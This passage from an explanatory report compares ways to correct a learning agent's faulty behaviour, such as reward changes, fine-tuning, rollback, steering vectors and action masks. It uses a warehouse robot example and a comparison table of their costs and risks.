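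The model's best accuracy was 41.6% with AutoRL, 32.1% with Codex and 31.3% with no changes. Live updates can't explain the whole gap. When Tang and colleagues had a different language model, GLM-5.2, run AutoRL, eight of its nine changes were live, but the best accuracy was only 32.9%. The choice of changes seems to have mattered at least as much as how they were made, although each figure comes from a single run.

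Pausing a run took fairly little time in itself. In a separate 14.7-day run on a coding model, training failed 11 times and took between 37 minutes and nearly five hours to resume each time. The interruptions totalled about 14 hours, or 4% of the run. The system saved a checkpoint after every step, so each failure destroyed little learning. Codex's run lost far more, 45% of its steps, by going back to old checkpoints.

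Withdrawing a live update restores the old setting but not the old weights. Going back to a checkpoint restores the weights too, but loses anything useful the agent has learned since then.

All the models in these tests were still in training, so a bad update wasted only time and computation. If the models had been deployed, users would have experienced the four changes that AutoRL withdrew.

### The interventions side by side

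The table compares the main interventions. The last row shows how many more trips the delivery robot makes through the aisle before it stops going there. The figures for a new reward and a reset assume a penalty of 3 points per aisle trip. A question mark means the evidence is missing or too limited to judge.

| | Exploration setting | New reward | Fine-tuning | Reset | Rollback | Steering vector | Mask or override |
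|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | None | Little, apart from the learning that follows | Moderate | High if the whole network relearns | None | Little | Little for a mask, more for a shield |
| New experience | None if the agent is frozen | None if the records allow relabelling | 18 minutes to 60 robot-hours in three robot tests | None with a good replay buffer, otherwise a lot | None | A few recordings | None |
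| Human work | Little | Defining the fault, looking for loopholes | Collecting data, tuning | Choosing layers and timing | Choosing a checkpoint | Choosing examples and a layer | Writing the rule, or constant supervision |
| Speed | Immediate | After enough learning | Minutes to weeks | After relearning | About a day for GPT-4o | Immediate once built | Immediate once built |
| Performance risk | Small, steady loss | Agent may stop doing its task | Early drop, lost skills | Sharp drop unless another network acts | Loss of later improvements | Side effects on other decisions | Agent can get stuck |
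| Safety risk | Random actions near hazards | Fault continues during learning | ? (few tests counted accidents) | Rose sharply in simulation | Old faults return | ? (little evidence near hazards) | Low if the rule covers every hazard |
| Re-checking | More repeated tests | Whole policy | Old skills as well as new ones | Everything | Little if conditions haven't changed | Other decisions, combined vectors | The rule and its fallback |
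| Undoing it | Restore the setting | Relabel again or load a checkpoint | Load a checkpoint | Load a checkpoint | Load the newer version | Switch it off | Switch it off |
| Further aisle trips | No end | 11 live, 0 with relabelled experience | Continue until the new version is ready | About 19 or 266, or 0 with relabelled experience | No end | No end, on 65% of trips | 0 |

The entries for undoing a change apply fully only to a frozen agent, since a learning agent keeps what it learned in the meantime.

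### What drives the differences

The number of aisle trips depends mainly on how the robot learns that the aisle is now a bad choice. With a mask, the robot doesn't need to learn this, because the operator has already ruled out the aisle. Relabelling adds the information to the robot's records. With a live penalty, the robot can learn the aisle's new value only by driving through it.

A reset adds to this work by erasing the outer route's correct value, which the robot then has to learn again. The number of aisle trips therefore depends on how often the robot's starting values lead it to try the outer route. Changing only the exploration setting never makes the robot prefer that route.

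With the mask, the robot still values the aisle at 6, so it will use the aisle on its next trip if the operator removes the mask. After the live penalty, the robot prefers the outer route on its own.

**How much of the old agent is kept** also affects how much data and computation a change needs. Fine-tuning kept most of the grasping arm's skill and needed less than 0.2% as much data as the original training, while Rerun had to learn everything again. An operator can also discard the weights but keep the experience. *From Pretraining to Proficiency* (2026) describes robots with small networks that correct their main policy's actions. New correcting networks are periodically trained on every successful attempt and a sample of the failures, and a person chooses which version to put on the robot. This relearning takes computation, but the robot doesn't have to act badly while the new networks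 learn.

**Some costs recur and others don't.** A supervisor who guards the aisle must be paid for as long as the robot runs. If supervision costs $30 an hour and fine-tuning costs $6,000 including tests, fine-tuning becomes cheaper after 200 hours of supervision. But if the warehouse layout changes every month and each change requires more fine-tuning, the supervisor may be cheaper. A mask or a steering vector must also be applied at every step, but this adds little computation, and a vector needs almost no storage.

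**The amount of checking needed depends on how many decisions might have changed.** A mask at the fork between the two routes directly alters one of the robot's 100 choices, and the operator knows which one. Fine-tuning could alter any of them, and may also require a new legal assessment if nobody planned for it. The operator can estimate the local switching cost by giving the old and new policies the same recorded states and counting how often their actions differ. Xu and colleagues used 512 states. Even if the policies agreed on all 512, they could still differ in about 0.6% of states, and a sample of ordinary trips may contain few dangerous states.
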